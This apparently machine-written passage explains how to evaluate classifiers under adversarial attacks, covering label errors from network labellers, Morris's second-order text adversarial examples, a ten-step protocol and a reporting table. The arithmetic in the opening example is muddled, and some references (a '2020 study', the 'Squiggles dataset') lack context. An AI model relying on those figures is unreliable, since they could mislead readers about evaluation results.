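Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of attacked images, and the network used as the labeller is wrong on three quarters of those images and right on all others. Measured accuracy is 1 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.60, or 90%. If the evaluator measured the labeller's error rate on clean images and found 5%, the correction gives 94.4%, while the model's true accuracy is 60%. Using the labeller's actual error rate on the attacked images, 30%, gives an impossible 150%.

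This situation is realistic because attacks often transfer between networks. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore warn against using a single network to label attacked images. They use the classes of the nearest original images instead, and suggest an extra class for images far from all of them. This method makes the labels independent of any particular network, but it tends to restore the original label after a small change, so it detects label flips poorly.

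The opposite error occurs when the labeller is wrong and the model is right. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, studied this problem in text attacks that replace words until a classifier changes its answer. A second network checks that the new sentence still means the same as the old one. If this checker wrongly accepts a change of meaning, the evaluation can count the classifier's correct answer as an error. Morris calls an edit that fools the checker a second-order adversarial example. A first-order example is an edit that the checker rightly accepts and that fools the classifier.

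In one case, the classifier must decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. The attack changes "men" to "women" and "sitting" to "standing". The classifier correctly switches from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the checker treats the two versions as equivalent. Scoring against the original label would count the classifier's correct answer as an error.

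An attack that searches over many edits encounters mistakes more often than the checker's ordinary error rate suggests. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of edits that change the true class, and the attack tries 100 such edits on one sentence. If the mistakes are independent, the attack finds at least one wrongly accepted edit 63% of the time. A good classifier changes its answer on that edit, so the attack counts it as a success. The checker's mistakes are therefore concentrated on inputs that the classifier gets right.

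Morris ran two attacks to compare checkers:

- The first-order attack replaces words with synonyms until the classifier is wrong, while the checker's similarity score stays above a threshold.
- The second-order attack replaces at least three words with antonyms and succeeds if the similarity score still stays above the threshold.

A good checker allows many first-order examples before it allows many second-order ones. Morris plots the success rates of the two attacks against each other as the threshold varies, and scores the checker by the area under the curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Across nine combinations of dataset and classifier, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, another similarity measure, scored lower in every combination, between 0.29 and 0.59.

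First-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones at every point on the curves. Morris takes this to suggest that most reported text attacks may be genuine. The evidence is indirect. The two attacks use different edits and searches, so their success rates do not give the share of invalid examples in an ordinary attack. An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its class. In one film review, the second-order attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", but the review was still negative and the classifier's answer still correct.

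Human judgements give a more direct estimate. Morris cites studies in which people judged that about 65% of the examples from two published attacks kept their original meaning. Suppose an attack with this validity rate lowers reported accuracy from 90% to 10%. Only 52 of the 80 percentage points then come from valid examples, so the attack shows that accuracy is at most 38%. The evaluator would have to search again for valid edits to the sentences that account for the other 28 points.

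### A protocol for the evaluation

1. Choose the question and the score before running an attack. Write down the true-label function and decide how to count inputs that have no recognisable class.
2. Choose attack sizes that range from no label flips to many. Space them closely where flips begin, because a wide gap can hide a dip in accuracy.
3. Use the whole attack budget on every input, including those that the model already gets wrong, and save each step. The saved steps also show what would have happened if the attack had stopped at the first change of answer.
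4. Score the attacked inputs against their original labels and apply the tests for weak attacks. Fix any faults before paying for new labels.
5. Mix attacked and clean inputs in random order. Hide the original class, the attack size and the model's answer from the labellers, and collect at least two labels per input. If this is too expensive, label random samples of both the apparent errors and the apparent successes, and weight them by the size of each group.
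6. Sort the attacked inputs by whether the true class changed and whether the model is right. Keep every original input in the denominator, with a separate group for unrecognisable inputs.
7. For each flipped input, label the first saved step at which the model's answer was no longer the original class. If the true class was still the same there, count the input as a label-preserving failure. If it had already changed, search again with flips forbidden.
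8. Estimate each input's distance to the true boundary before and after the attack. If the search needs gradients from a network, use a different network from the one under test.
9. Correct for label error at each attack size. If a network supplied the labels, have people check a sample of the attacked inputs first, since accuracy on clean inputs says little about its errors under attack.
10. Calculate uncertainty by resampling the original inputs, keeping all attacked versions of an input together.

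The last step matters because the same inputs appear at every attack size. Suppose 60 of 1,000 inputs change from wrong to right between two sizes and 30 change from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two sizes as independent samples would give the wrong standard error.

Results from small groups need particular care because they are imprecise. In the 2020 study, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of 21 digits, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 55%.

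### What to report

The four groups from the protocol contain most of the information a reader needs. They are listed below for the linear model with m = 0.95 and the full step.

| Share of all inputs | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class unchanged, model right | 53.6% | 26.6% | 3.6% |
| Class unchanged, model wrong | 9.9% | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Class changed, model right | 29.0% | 60.7% | 93.3% |
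| Class changed, model wrong | 7.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

Adding the two "model right" rows gives recomputed-label accuracy. With two classes, adding the first and last rows gives original-label accuracy.

An attack can also change the mix of classes. In the main Squiggles dataset, 65.2% of curves do not cross themselves, so a classifier that always answers "no crossing" has 65.2% accuracy. If an attack removed all crossings from 60% of the crossing curves and added one to 10% of the others, this constant classifier's accuracy would rise to 79.6%. An evaluator should therefore report the constant classifier's accuracy alongside the model's at each attack size.

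A full report gives:

- the label flip rate at each attack size, and the share of inputs that nobody could label
- accuracy for flipped and unflipped inputs, with all four groups also shown as shares of the original test set
- original-label accuracy on the same attacked inputs
- the distribution of distances to the true boundary before and after the attack, and whether these are exact values or upper bounds
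- the norm, the space attacked, the number and length of steps, and the number of restarts
- the stopping rule, the treatment of inputs that were already wrong, and whether the attack returns its last point or its best one
- the source of the labels, the number of labels per input, the rate of disagreement and the estimated label error at each attack size
- the mix of true classes at each attack size
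- uncertainty intervals for each accuracy and for the rise between attack sizes, including uncertainty in the label error rate
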